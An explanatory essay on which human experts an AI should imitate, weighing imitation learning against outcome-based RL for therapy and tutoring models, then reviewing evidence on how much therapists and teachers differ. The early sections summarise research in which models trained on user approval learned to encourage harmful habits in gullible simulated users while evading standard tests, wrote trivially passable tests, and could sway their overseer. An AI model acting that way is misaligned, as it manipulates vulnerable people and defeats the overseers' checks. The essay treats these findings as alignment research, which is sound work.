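# Variation in practitioner effectiveness and choosing which experts an AI should imitate

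## What it means for an AI to imitate a practitioner

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to do psychotherapy and has session transcripts from several hundred therapists. The therapists worked in different styles with different clients, only some of whom got better. The developer has to decide which transcripts to train on. Using all of them would produce a model that behaves like a blend of all the therapists, and using fewer requires some way of choosing. Anyone who wants a model to tutor like a teacher faces the same decision.

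In *imitation learning*, a model learns to reproduce what people, called *demonstrators*, did in recorded situations. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) treat both imitator and demonstrator as policies, or rules for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. They want events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. The main alternative is *outcome optimization*, in which the developer lets the model act, measures some result in the people the model deals with, and trains it to do whatever raises that result. This training usually uses reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that make rewarded actions more likely.

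### One exchange, scored two ways

For example, a client in therapy for social anxiety says in his eighth session that he has decided to skip his sister's wedding and already feels much better. The therapist says the relief makes sense, then asks how he felt a month after the last gathering he skipped. The question is mildly unwelcome, but therapists ask it because avoidance brings quick relief and tends to keep the anxiety going.

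Under imitation learning, the model receives the conversation up to the client's announcement and assigns a probability to each possible reply. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the reply the therapist actually gave. If *s* is the situation, *a* is the therapist's recorded reply and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gives that reply, training maximizes the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all the recorded situations. No term in the sum depends on the client's later condition, so the adjustment is the same whether he goes to the wedding or stays at home.

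Under outcome optimization, the model writes a reply of its own, a client responds, and a measurement follows: a star rating after the session, say, or a symptom questionnaire three months on. In the standard form of RL, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out as the baseline for their own method, the model learns to act so as to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

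where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the later ones count. If the reward is the star rating, congratulating the client on his decision will probably beat the therapist's question. If it is the questionnaire at three months, the question may well win. That is the appeal of the method: given a long enough view, it could find the therapist's reply without a therapist, and perhaps a better one.

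### Why a measured result can reward manipulation

A questionnaire records what the client writes on it. A model can change his answers by helping him sit through a wedding, but also by persuading him that the fear he still has is ordinary shyness and not worth writing down.

The second route is a case of *manipulation*, which here means changing what a person believes, wants or reports by means that bypass their judgment or that they would reject if they understood them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence that a person can scrutinise, from manipulation, which circumvents or weakens their capacity to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*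 (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses rational agency. Its test of whether a person would consent if they understood what was happening applies only to deception, but the definition used here extends that test to manipulation. The definition here also covers reports, because a client can report improvement without feeling any better. None of these definitions rules out the use of emotion, which therapy could hardly do without, and Anthropic counts emotional appeals as legitimate when they are accurate and relevant.

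Outcome measures are poor at detecting manipulation defined this way. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts a person's deliberation, but it may not cause outcome harm. Their experiments, with 10,101 participants, measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour shifted after talking to a model. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" because honest argument can cause a shift as easily as manipulation can. A fall in a symptom score could likewise result from either honest methods or manipulation.

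In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on user approval leads it to give harmful replies. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, the users voiced a wish to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users responsive to such replies and wrote hints of gullibility or dependence into those users' background descriptions. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity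 showed no difference between this model and the original. Because the users were simulated by language models, the result shows that training on approval can produce this behavior, but not how often real clients would approve of such replies.

Sincere ratings do not remove the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study cases where a system changes the preferences people use to judge it. In their toy example, a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first push loses 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but each later push gains 100 because his preferences have changed and he now approves. Over three or more steps the gains outweigh the loss, even though Bob rates honestly throughout. Therapy is a difficult case because its purpose is to change how the client sees things. Holding to the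 client's original preferences does not solve the problem either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues expect that a chatbot optimized for those preferences would encourage unhealthy patterns of thought if the client endorsed them at the outset.

### What a short horizon removes

One response is *myopic training*, which gives a model no credit for the later consequences of its actions. This sets γ to 0 in the formula above, leaving only r₀. A model that spends ten sessions making a client dependent then gets no credit in those sessions for the high rating this produces in the eleventh. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary RL gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while their myopic method limits that incentive to the present ones. They also trained a model to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. The model learned to write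 tests that were trivial to pass under ordinary RL, but not under the myopic method.

Training with a short horizon protects against plans that need several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent a single flattering reply that pleases at once. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the therapy conversations were one reply long, so the model learned to encourage harmful habits even with the shortest possible horizon. A short horizon can even make matters worse, because training ignores the later harm of bad influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement at first but later erodes trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

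A model optimized over fewer than N steps also cannot learn, from its reward, any kind of influence that takes N steps. Carroll and colleagues give both manipulating someone's preferences and teaching them a complex concept as examples of what is lost. The question about the wedding brings no immediate reward, and neither does a teacher's decision to let a pupil struggle with fractions for a week before explaining them. Yet this kind of slow influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring or therapy system.

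Farquhar and colleagues try to restore foresight by having an overseer score each action by how useful it looks for the future. The model maximizes that approval together with the immediate reward, without anyone waiting to see what happens. A senior clinician could read the wedding exchange and give the therapist's question a high score. However, the model learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee, so the method excludes good strategies that no overseer understands along with the bad ones. The model also still has an incentive to sway the overseer. If the approval comes to depend on observed outcomes, multi-step gaming can return even though the training is myopic.

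Some critics of myopic training doubt that the compromise holds even without observed outcomes. They argue that to score the first session properly, an overseer has to predict the next twenty. A prediction detailed enough for the overseer to recognise a good course of therapy would also reproduce whatever in those sessions would have persuaded the overseer, and one too coarse to do that would be too coarse to train a capable model. This seems too strong for therapy, where a clinician can often see that a reply is sound without simulating the months that follow. Even so, the compromise's weak point is that someone still has to judge what the model's action will bring about.

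### The case for imitation

Imitation doesn't need that judge. The therapist who asked about the wedding was thinking about the coming months. A model that reproduces her question also reproduces the result of her foresight, even though its training never rewarded it for its effect on anyone.

Defenders of imitation within alignment research make the argument precise by comparing it with approval. An overseer who approves or disapproves must estimate what the model's action will achieve, and the model can gain by distorting the estimate. A demonstrator has a different job, which is to give her own best answer. She may think hard about what *her* answer will achieve. Nobody assesses what the *model's* answer will achieve; the training procedure only measures the distance between the two. A manipulative reply therefore gains nothing by succeeding, and scores well only if the demonstrator would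 have given it. (The defenders had in mind a scheme called imitative amplification, where the demonstrator is a human assisted by copies of the model, but the reasoning does not depend on the assistance.)

The opposing side has several replies. One is algebraic. Let M(*s*, *a*) be any score that training attaches to an action on the spot, closeness to a demonstrator included. Then the long-horizon reward

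R = M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s*′, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, has the same best policy as M. Any myopic scheme thus has a far-sighted twin, and short-sightedness as such cannot be what makes a scheme safe. Defenders of imitation can grant this. Their case rests on where M comes from, and a reward rebuilt from resemblance to a therapist still contains no measurement of a client.

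A more damaging reply is that if the demonstrator is a product of outcome optimization, copying it step by step yields much the same behaviour as running the optimization directly. Defenders of imitation answer that an imitator would also copy the demonstrator's quirks, which an optimizer would drop. That is true but not very reassuring. If a therapist has learned over twenty years which remarks get grateful ratings, an AI that imitates the therapist will learn to make those remarks too, whatever its training measures.

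What goes on inside the model is also disputed. To predict someone who plans, a model must be able to follow plans, and it might end up pursuing the therapist's goals by its own judgment instead of doing what the therapist would do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to the most extreme scenarios of this kind, in which some subroutine of an imitator takes over and causes human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. This argument is persuasive for extinction but does not extend to manipulation, because people often manipulate one another, and an accurate imitator of a manipulative therapist would do the same.

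Two practical limits apply whichever side is right. First, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda warn that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. For example, a clumsy reply may provoke a reaction that none of the recorded therapists faced, and the transcripts then offer little guidance. Their imitator asks the demonstrator when it is uncertain, which a deployed chatbot usually cannot do. Second, a commercial model is not a pure imitator. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as RL agents held close to a base model that only predicts. Training such a model on therapy transcripts adds imitation on top of earlier reward training.

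### Whom to imitate

Imitation also limits how well a model can perform. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for training AI on human feedback, observes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency, and concludes that imitation is unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says imitation shares many of the safety benefits of its own proposal, because both try to produce only what safe humans would produce. It also sees no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it learned from. This limit may be acceptable to a developer who would be content with a model as good as a good therapist, but it makes the choice of whom to imitate matter a great deal. The safety argument depends on the same choice, since somebody has to check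 that the humans being imitated are safe. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) still lists learning to tell safe teachers from unsafe ones as a direction for future research.

Training a model by imitation moves the difficulty from scoring the model to choosing which practitioners it should imitate, and on what evidence. Therapists and teachers vary in how much they help people, so the developer can't use just any competent sample. The obvious remedy is to keep the transcripts of therapists whose clients improved most, but that selection lets client outcomes back into the training.

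## How much therapists differ in their results

Keeping only the best therapists' transcripts is worthwhile only if some therapists get clearly better results than others. An early hint that they do came in 1974, when Ricks compared two therapists who had treated emotionally disturbed adolescents. Four of the first therapist's 15 patients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the second therapist's 13. The adolescents had nicknamed the first therapist "supershrink". *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) begins its history of the subject with this case. A comparison of two therapists and 28 patients is too small to show how much therapists differ in general.

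### Measuring the therapist effect

The usual measure is the *therapist effect*, the share of the variation in patient outcomes that lies between therapists. Statisticians also call it the intraclass correlation. Let σₜ² be the variance between therapists and σₑ² the variance among patients who see the same therapist. Then

therapist effect = σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

If the result is 0, knowing who treated a patient doesn't help predict how the patient fared. If it is 1, each therapist's patients all end up in the same condition, and outcomes differ only between therapists.

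Researchers estimate the two variances with a *multilevel model*, which treats patients as members of groups, one group per therapist. A simple version is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is the final symptom score of patient *i* of therapist *j*, xᵢⱼ is the same patient's score at intake, uⱼ is what the therapist adds or subtracts, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. Therapists' averages would differ a little even if all therapists were equally good, because each sees a limited number of patients. The model estimates this chance spread from the variation among patients of the same therapist, and counts only the remaining spread as σₜ². However, uⱼ absorbs anything that one therapist's patients have in common. If a therapist works in a poor district and the model has no measure of poverty, the district's effect shows up as the therapist's.

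Ignoring how patients are grouped by therapist can seriously mislead researchers. Saxon and Barkham (2012), in *Patterns of therapist variability*, describe a British trial that at first seemed to show cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) outperforming a psychodynamic treatment for depression. A later analysis traced the difference to the poor results of one therapist who delivered the psychodynamic treatment.

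### Estimates from trials and routine care

Crits-Christoph and colleagues published the first quantitative summary, *Meta‐Analysis of Therapist Effects in Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, in 1991. They calculated the therapists' share of the variance in outcomes for 27 treatment groups from 15 studies. The average was 8.6%, and the studies ranged from 0% to 48%.

Baldwin and Imel's 2013 review, which Johns and colleagues summarise and update, covered 46 studies that treated their therapists as a sample from a wider population. The therapist effect was 5% overall, about 3% in the 29 clinical trials and about 7% in the 17 studies of routine care. The studies included 1,218 therapists in total, but the median study had only nine.

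Johns and colleagues then gathered 20 studies published between 2012 and 2016, with a median of 57.5 therapists per study. The estimates ranged from 0.2% to 29%, with a weighted average of 5%. Trials gave higher estimates than studies of routine care, the reverse of what Baldwin and Imel had found, but there were only three trials. One had only three nurses delivering the treatment. Another produced the 29% estimate, and the effect disappeared when its researchers excluded one of their ten therapists.

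Some recent estimates are much lower. Delgadillo, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022), in *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, pooled six trials that compared usual care with care in which therapists received reports on their patients' progress. Among 4,549 patients and 131 therapists, the therapist effect was 1.1% after adjustment for severity at intake, and slightly smaller, at 0.9%, with feedback. Feliciano, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression*, studied 8,145 clients of 44 therapists in routine care. Therapists explained 1.5% of the variance in how anxiety changed over time, 1.4% for depression, and 2.3% for whether clients completed the treatment.

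### Why the estimates vary so much

One possible reason is that treatment manuals make therapists behave more alike. Crits-Christoph and colleagues found smaller differences between therapists where they followed a manual, and also where they were more experienced. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) compared two degrees of standardization within one Dutch trial. Therapists accounted for 2–6% of the variance in outcomes in a highly structured CBT and 10–16% in a more flexible psychodynamic therapy. The gap was statistically significant on only one of three outcome measures, the clinician-rated one. The therapists also differed in training. Of the 35 psychodynamic therapists, 23 were psychiatrists or psychiatry residents, while all the CBT therapists were psychologists.

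Therapists' results can differ even when they follow a protocol. At a 2015 conference, Nick Firth presented data on 56 practitioners in an English service who gave brief, heavily scripted help to 6,111 patients. The practitioners accounted for 6–7% of the variance in outcomes, according to a blog report of the meeting, Good Medicine's *Warwick BABCP conference* (2015). A study of a very similar service, using the same questionnaires, found about 1%. Johns and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the analysis, because the second study added individual sessions as a separate level of the model and did not adjust for patients' severity at intake.

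Trials also include a narrower range of therapists, because researchers select and supervise them. James, Saxon and Barkham (2024) argue that this selection and the small number of therapists make trial estimates either too low or unreliable. Their paper, *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, describes how one English service reduced the differences between its therapists. A German trial produced one such unreliable estimate. Petter, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, analysed its 255 patients with chronic depression and 79 therapists, all working from manuals under supervision. They estimated the therapist effect at 1.1%, but the 95% interval ran from 0% to 8.1%, a range that includes nearly every average in the literature.

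How much therapists differ also depends on their patients. Ricks's two therapists seem to have diverged mainly in how they responded to the most disturbed adolescents, and later studies fit that pattern. In the review by Johns and colleagues, therapists accounted for an average of 2.4% of the variation in outcomes at university counselling centres, where clients tend to have milder problems. The figure was 12% in a study of American veterans and 21% in one of patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, though both studies were small.

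Longer treatment seems to widen the gap as well. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016) found an overall therapist effect of 5.8% after adjusting for the kinds of patients each therapist saw. The effect was 2% for patients who had two sessions and 40% for those who had 20 or more. The 40% figure calls for caution because patients who stay for 20 sessions are not a random sample, and the therapist may influence who stays. Still, the direction makes sense, since a therapist has little chance to do better or worse than a colleague in two sessions. This may also explain the low figures for internet-delivered CBT, where clients typically work through prepared lessons with brief support.

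Some of the high estimates are probably noise. In Johns and colleagues' 20 studies, those with more therapists tended to find smaller effects (a correlation of −0.67). Because a variance cannot be negative, chance can raise a small study's estimate from a true value of 5% to 25%, but cannot lower it to −15%. If researchers are also more likely to publish large effects, the average estimate will be too high. For ordinary talking therapy, 5% is still a reasonable working figure, because most of the larger studies of routine care found values close to it. Where therapists give brief support within a fixed programme, 1–2% looks more likely.

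### What a small percentage is worth

Variance is measured in squared units, which is partly why 5% sounds negligible. The square root puts the therapist effect on the same scale as the outcome. If the standard deviation of patient outcomes is 1, the standard deviation between therapists is √0.05, or 0.22, when the therapist effect is 5%, and √0.015, or 0.12, when it is 1.5%. A patient whose therapist is one standard deviation better than average can expect an outcome 0.22 or 0.12 patient standard deviations better than that of a similar patient with an average therapist. If therapists' abilities follow a normal distribution, about one therapist in six is at least that good.

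Suppose that 60% of an average therapist's patients recover, and that outcomes are normally distributed with recovery as a cut-off point. With a therapist one standard deviation better than average, a little over 68% would recover if the therapist effect is 5%, and about 65% if it is 1.5%. In the German trial, where patients started at an average of 27 points on a depression scale, the estimated effect of 1.1% corresponded to a standard deviation between therapists of about one point, a difference few patients would notice.

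A gain of this size justifies careful selection only if enough people receive it. Eight extra recoveries per hundred patients is a modest improvement in one therapist's caseload, but a model that reproduced the better therapist's results, if imitation can do that at all, would raise the recovery rate by the same amount among all its users.

### Saxon and Barkham's 119 therapists

Saxon and Barkham's study of British primary care gives the most detailed picture of what the percentages mean for patients. They started with records of 70,245 patients referred to counselling and psychological therapy services. Most patients had gone to the next available therapist, which limited therapists' ability to pick easy cases, and therapy usually lasted six or seven sessions. They kept only therapists who had at least 30 eligible patients and had questionnaires from before and after treatment for at least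 90% of them. The 90% requirement guards against therapists who collect final scores mainly from patients who have improved. The final sample had 119 therapists and 10,786 patients, all of whom had reached a planned end to their treatment.

Patients filled in the CORE-OM, a 34-item questionnaire about wellbeing, symptoms, daily functioning and risk of harm to themselves or others, scored from 0 to 40. Saxon and Barkham counted a patient as recovered if the score fell by at least 5 points, from 10 or above to below 10. By this standard, 61.6% of the patients who started at 10 or above recovered.

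The therapist effect was 6.6% for a patient of average severity. It ranged from 1% for patients with very mild problems to 10% for the most distressed, so the choice of therapist mattered most for the patients in the worst condition. At 10%, a therapist one standard deviation better than average improves a patient's outcome by 0.32 standard deviations.

To compare individual therapists, the researchers took each one's estimated contribution, the uⱼ in the formula above, and drew a 95% confidence interval around it. For 79 of the 119 therapists the interval included the average. Another 21 were reliably better than average and 19 reliably worse. The three groups' patients had begun therapy with nearly identical scores but finished it in very different condition:

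| Group | Therapists | Average score before | Average score after | Patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 19 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 46.1% |
| Average | 79 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 59.2% |
| Above average | 21 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 76.5% |

Individual therapists' recovery rates ranged from 23.5% to 95.6%. Few patients in any group got reliably worse, but 1.6% of the weakest therapists' patients did, compared with 0.5% of the strongest therapists' patients. About half of the above-average therapists also had results that declined less than usual when their patients were more severely distressed.

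Saxon and Barkham then calculated how the 19 weakest therapists had affected patient recovery. Without those therapists and their 1,947 patients, the overall recovery rate rose from 61.6% to 64.9% and the therapist effect fell to 4.6%. They also calculated how many of those patients would have recovered with therapists who had the average recovery rate of the remaining 100. Of the 1,704 who had started at 10 or above, 1,049 would have recovered instead of 786, a gain of 263 (the paper prints 265), or about 15 in every 100. The calculation suggests that a developer would gain something just by leaving out the weakest therapists, without having to find the very best.

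The gap between the groups is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The researchers sorted therapists by their patients' outcomes and then compared the groups on those same outcomes, so luck widened the gap. Comparing the groups on a second set of patients would have been a fairer test. The model also could not separate the effects of therapists from those of the sites where they worked, because ten of the 22 sites had only one or two therapists. Some of the apparent differences between therapists may therefore be due to their clinics.

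### Whether "large" is the right word

Therapists have a personal stake in this debate. Most of the researchers at a meeting on therapist effects practised therapy and trained other therapists, and Hill and Castonguay (2017) report Bruce Wampold's remark that this made the discussion heated.

Sceptics can point out that a therapist effect of 5% leaves 95% of the variation to other causes, including the patients themselves, events in their lives and measurement error, and that two thirds of Saxon and Barkham's therapists were statistically indistinguishable from average. The 6.6% figure also depends partly on which variables the model contained. It would have been 7.8% if the researchers had not also adjusted for how many high-risk patients each therapist had, and a further adjustment might have lowered it again.

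King, Orr and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly in *Understanding the Therapist Contribution to Psychotherapy Outcome*, using 15 studies that had randomly assigned people to receive the same treatment from a therapist or through self-help. If therapists differ a great deal, outcomes should vary more among people who had a therapist. Outcomes varied about equally in both groups, and the average results were similar too. King and colleagues concluded that differences between therapists do not play a major role in outcomes.

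The finding about variation is weaker than it looks, because the test could hardly have detected a therapist effect of the usual size. Removing a source of 5% of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 2.5%. With 723 people completing treatment, split roughly equally between the two conditions, chance alone would typically shift the ratio of the two standard deviations by about 5%. The study is evidence against therapist effects of 30% or 40% of the variance, but few researchers would defend an average that high.

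Those who call the effect large reply that critics compare it with the wrong thing. In a passage quoted in Good Medicine, Baldwin and Imel note that studies comparing therapy with a waiting list usually find a difference of at most one standard deviation, which corresponds to about 20% of the variance in outcome. That 20% includes everything therapy does. The quality of the relationship between therapist and patient accounts for about 5% of the variance, and how closely therapists follow the treatment protocol accounts for roughly none. Baldwin and Imel write that, by that standard, the 5% due to differences between therapists is "not so bad".

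The reply is fair, but readers could wrongly conclude from it that therapists account for a quarter of what therapy achieves. That conclusion is mistaken because the 20% describes variation among treated and untreated people together, while the 5% describes variation among treated people only. Standard deviations are easier to compare. Having therapy instead of waiting improves outcomes by up to 1.0 standard deviations, and having a therapist one standard deviation better than average improves them by 0.22. The better therapist adds roughly a fifth of the benefit of therapy, and more than a fifth if, as Good Medicine argues, comparisons with waiting lists exaggerate that benefit. "Large" is too strong a word for this difference, but a health service would have good reason to adopt a new treatment with the same advantage over the old one.

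### Physiotherapists in Denmark

Other practitioners may not differ as much as psychotherapists do. In *Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes*, Obasohan, Palmer and colleagues (2026) studied GLA:D, a Danish programme for people with osteoarthritis of the hip or knee. Over eight weeks, groups of patients attend two or three education sessions and 12 supervised exercise sessions. The practitioners, mostly physiotherapists, all complete the same two-day training. Estimates of the therapist effect in five earlier studies of physiotherapy and similar care ranged from 1% to 12%, but none of those studies had more than 68 practitioners in a single analysis. The 2026 study used Danish registry data on 657 practitioners and 23,021 patients.

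About 52% of patients with a recorded result reported at least a 30% reduction in pain after three months. Therapists accounted for 0.7% of the variation in whether patients improved this much (95% interval 0.5% to 0.9%). Adjusting for age, weight, initial pain and many other characteristics barely changed the figure. More than a quarter of patients had no pain score at three months, so Obasohan and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically. When they used only complete records, the therapist effect roughly doubled, but the upper end of the interval was below 3% for every outcome they examined. If therapists account for 0.7% of the variation, patients of a therapist one standard deviation better than average have outcomes 0.08 standard deviations better than average.

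Exercising in a group may have reduced the therapists' influence, since patients also affect one another. Obasohan and colleagues see two other possible explanations: either nearly all the therapists have the skills the programme requires, or patients' results do not depend much on those skills. The registry data are not enough to tell which is correct. In either case, the researchers see no good reason to put more effort into selecting therapists for the programme, and a developer who wanted a model to imitate its staff would gain very little by looking for the best ones.

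## How much teachers differ in their results

Schools keep better records of results than clinics do. American schools typically test students in mathematics and reading every year from third to eighth grade, roughly ages 8 to 14, and administrative files link students to their teachers. Economists use these data to estimate a teacher's *value-added*, which is how much more the teacher's students gain than their earlier scores and circumstances predict.

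### From test scores to value-added

The best-known estimates come from New York City. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, used 18 million test scores from more than 2.5 million children. They put each score on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and they treat it as a sum:

score = βX + μ + θ + ε

X is what the researchers know about the student beforehand, and β is how much each fact counts. μ is the teacher's value-added. θ covers anything that affects the whole class on one occasion, such as noise from drilling outside during the test, and ε covers everything else specific to the student. The model closely resembles the one for therapists, with last year's test in place of the intake questionnaire.

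The estimate takes three steps. First, the researchers predict each student's score from the previous year's scores and from characteristics such as poverty and special educational needs. If they predict 0.30 for a student and she scores 0.45, her residual is 0.15. Next, they average the residuals of everyone in the teacher's class. An average of 0.12 means the class scored that much higher than predicted. Some of that difference is luck, so they finally move the estimate toward the average for all teachers, moving it further when they have less data.

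Chetty and colleagues refined the method by giving recent classes more weight, because teachers' performance drifts over the years. They also estimated a teacher's value-added in each year only from that teacher's classes in other years. Otherwise, an unusually able class would raise both the teacher's estimate and the results used to check it. Saxon and Barkham's comparison of strong and weak therapists has this problem.

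Value-added measures more than what the teacher does in the classroom. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, point out that parents may respond to the teacher their child gets, for instance by helping more with homework. School records don't include that help, so its effect is counted as the teacher's.

### How large the differences are

Simon Burgess's *Understanding teacher effectiveness to raise pupil attainment*, a review for IZA World of Labor, reports that a teacher one standard deviation better than average typically raises students' scores by 0.1–0.2 standard deviations, usually more in mathematics than in other subjects. In New York, Chetty and colleagues found effects of about 0.14 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.10 in English. A gain of 0.14 would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 56th percentile after one year. Koedel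 and colleagues cite estimates that a teacher one standard deviation better raises scores more than cutting the class by ten students would.

*The Importance of Student-Teacher Matching* (Ahn, Aucejo and James, 2025) estimated larger differences among about 17,000 fourth and fifth grade teachers in North Carolina, with standard deviations of 0.24 in mathematics and 0.15 in reading. Its model gives each teacher a separate effect for each year. Because these teachers had one class a year, the estimates probably attribute some chance events in the class to the teacher. The true spread may also vary from place to place.

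About 85% of the variation in teachers' results in New York was between teachers in the same school. A developer looking for recordings of good teaching would therefore need to select individual teachers, not just the schools with the best teachers on average.

### Following students into adulthood

A teacher could raise scores by drilling students for the test without teaching them anything useful. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) examined whether the gains matter later by linking the school files to federal tax records for 1.1 million of the students. The records showed whether the students had gone to college and what they earned.

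The researchers first compared students whose teachers differed in value-added but whose classes had similar earlier scores and backgrounds. One year with a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of being in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from a base of 37%. The researchers then compared successive groups of students in schools where teachers had changed. When a strong fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next group of fourth-graders has weaker teaching on average than the group before, although the families are much the same. This comparison gave a similar estimate of 0.86 percentage points.

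At age 28, the better teacher's former students earned about 1.3% more a year. If that percentage held for a whole career, the gain would total about $39,000 per student, or $7,000 in present value at age 12. Girls with better teachers were also less likely to have a child in their teens. These estimates leave out the top 1% of teachers, whose results showed signs of test manipulation.

The earnings figure is less certain than the college figure because it comes only from the first method. The estimate based on staff changes was too imprecise for earnings. The earnings figure also captures only the part of a teacher's influence that goes along with raising test scores, so it would miss the effect of a teacher who made students more persistent without improving their scores.

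Only about a quarter of the original gain in test scores remains after three or four years. Yet the effect on earnings is 1.3%, close to the 1.5% that the original gain would predict. The teaching may have a lasting benefit that employers pay for but later tests miss, though the tax records can't show what it is.

### The dispute over bias

A teacher with high value-added may have received students who were about to improve anyway. Schools don't usually assign students to teachers at random. In a survey that Koedel and colleagues describe, Arizona principals said that when assigning students, they considered how students got along with particular teachers and what parents wanted. Ordinary school data don't include either factor.

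In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein tested the models used to estimate teachers' effects. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what a student learned in fourth grade, so a sound model should show no such effect. He found that future teachers appeared to have large effects on past gains. He concluded that schools sorted students in ways the models didn't account for, and that the estimates didn't measure what teachers caused.

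Goldhaber and Chaplin showed that Rothstein's check can reject a model whose estimates contain no bias, and Kinsler showed that it performs poorly in small samples. Chetty and colleagues found the same kind of sorting in New York but calculated that it barely distorted their estimates. These replies weaken Rothstein's inference, but they don't prove that value-added is accurate. Proving that requires a test on new students.

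Kane and Staiger tested estimates of teachers' effectiveness in a 2008 experiment, and Kane and other colleagues ran a larger one in 2013. They made the estimates from ordinary classes, then randomly assigned whole class lists within small groups of teachers for the following year. If the estimates are right, students assigned to a teacher rated 0.10 higher should score 0.10 higher, a ratio of 1. The ratios in the 2008 experiment were 0.85 in mathematics and 0.99 in reading. In the 2013 experiment, which combined value-added with other measures of teaching, they were 1.04 in mathematics and 0.70 in reading.

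None of the four ratios differed significantly from 1, but the margins of error were wide enough to allow a fairly large bias. The experiments also covered only teachers whose principals agreed to let researchers swap their classes. All the swaps were within a school, so the experiments provide little evidence about sorting between schools.

The study of staff changes covers some of that gap, since teachers often move between schools. Chetty and colleagues compared the change in scores that value-added predicted with the actual change. The prediction was off by 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1%. Models that left out last year's scores were off by more than 40%, while a model using only the student's own earlier scores was off by about 5%.

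Rothstein objected to this method too, showing that changes in teaching staff were also correlated with changes in students' scores from the year before, which the new teachers shouldn't have affected. Chetty and colleagues accepted the correlation but traced it to overlap in the data. A teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade, for example, may already have taught some of the new class. When they excluded such teachers, most of the correlation with earlier scores disappeared and the effect on current scores hardly changed. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger applied the method to another city in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* and also found no bias.

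The newest evidence gives Rothstein's original worry some support. On the day of the state exam, teachers in North Carolina had to rate each student's mastery from 1 to 4 before seeing the results. Nearly 40% of the ratings differed from the level the student then reached. In *The Role of Teacher Private Information in Predicting Student Test Scores*, Aucejo, Gok Karci and Ugalde Araya (2026) found that the ratings helped predict the student's score a year later, usually under a different teacher, even after accounting for the exam result. The differences were therefore not just mistakes. In mathematics, the teacher's private knowledge added more to the prediction than gender, race, poverty, special education and English-learner status combined.

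Standard value-added models leave this knowledge out. When Aucejo and colleagues included it, only 67% of the mathematics teachers and 63% of the reading teachers who had ranked in the bottom 5% stayed there. They also found that this knowledge was correlated with teachers' value-added, as one would expect if schools use it when forming classes.

This is compatible with the small average errors in New York and Los Angeles. Many teachers score close to any cut-off, so a modest correction can move a large share of them across it. Researchers can rely on value-added to describe a large group of teachers, but estimates for individual teachers are much less certain, and a developer choosing which teachers to record needs those to be right.

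### Good at raising scores, and good at what else

Estimates of who teaches mathematics well can differ even between two mathematics tests. Koedel and colleagues describe a comparison of teachers' value-added on the "procedures" and "problem solving" parts of a single test, which found a correlation of only about 0.30. Later studies with more data or less noise found correlations of 0.50 to 0.59. Much of the difference is probably measurement error, but a developer choosing teachers by one test would still pick many teachers that a developer using the other would not.

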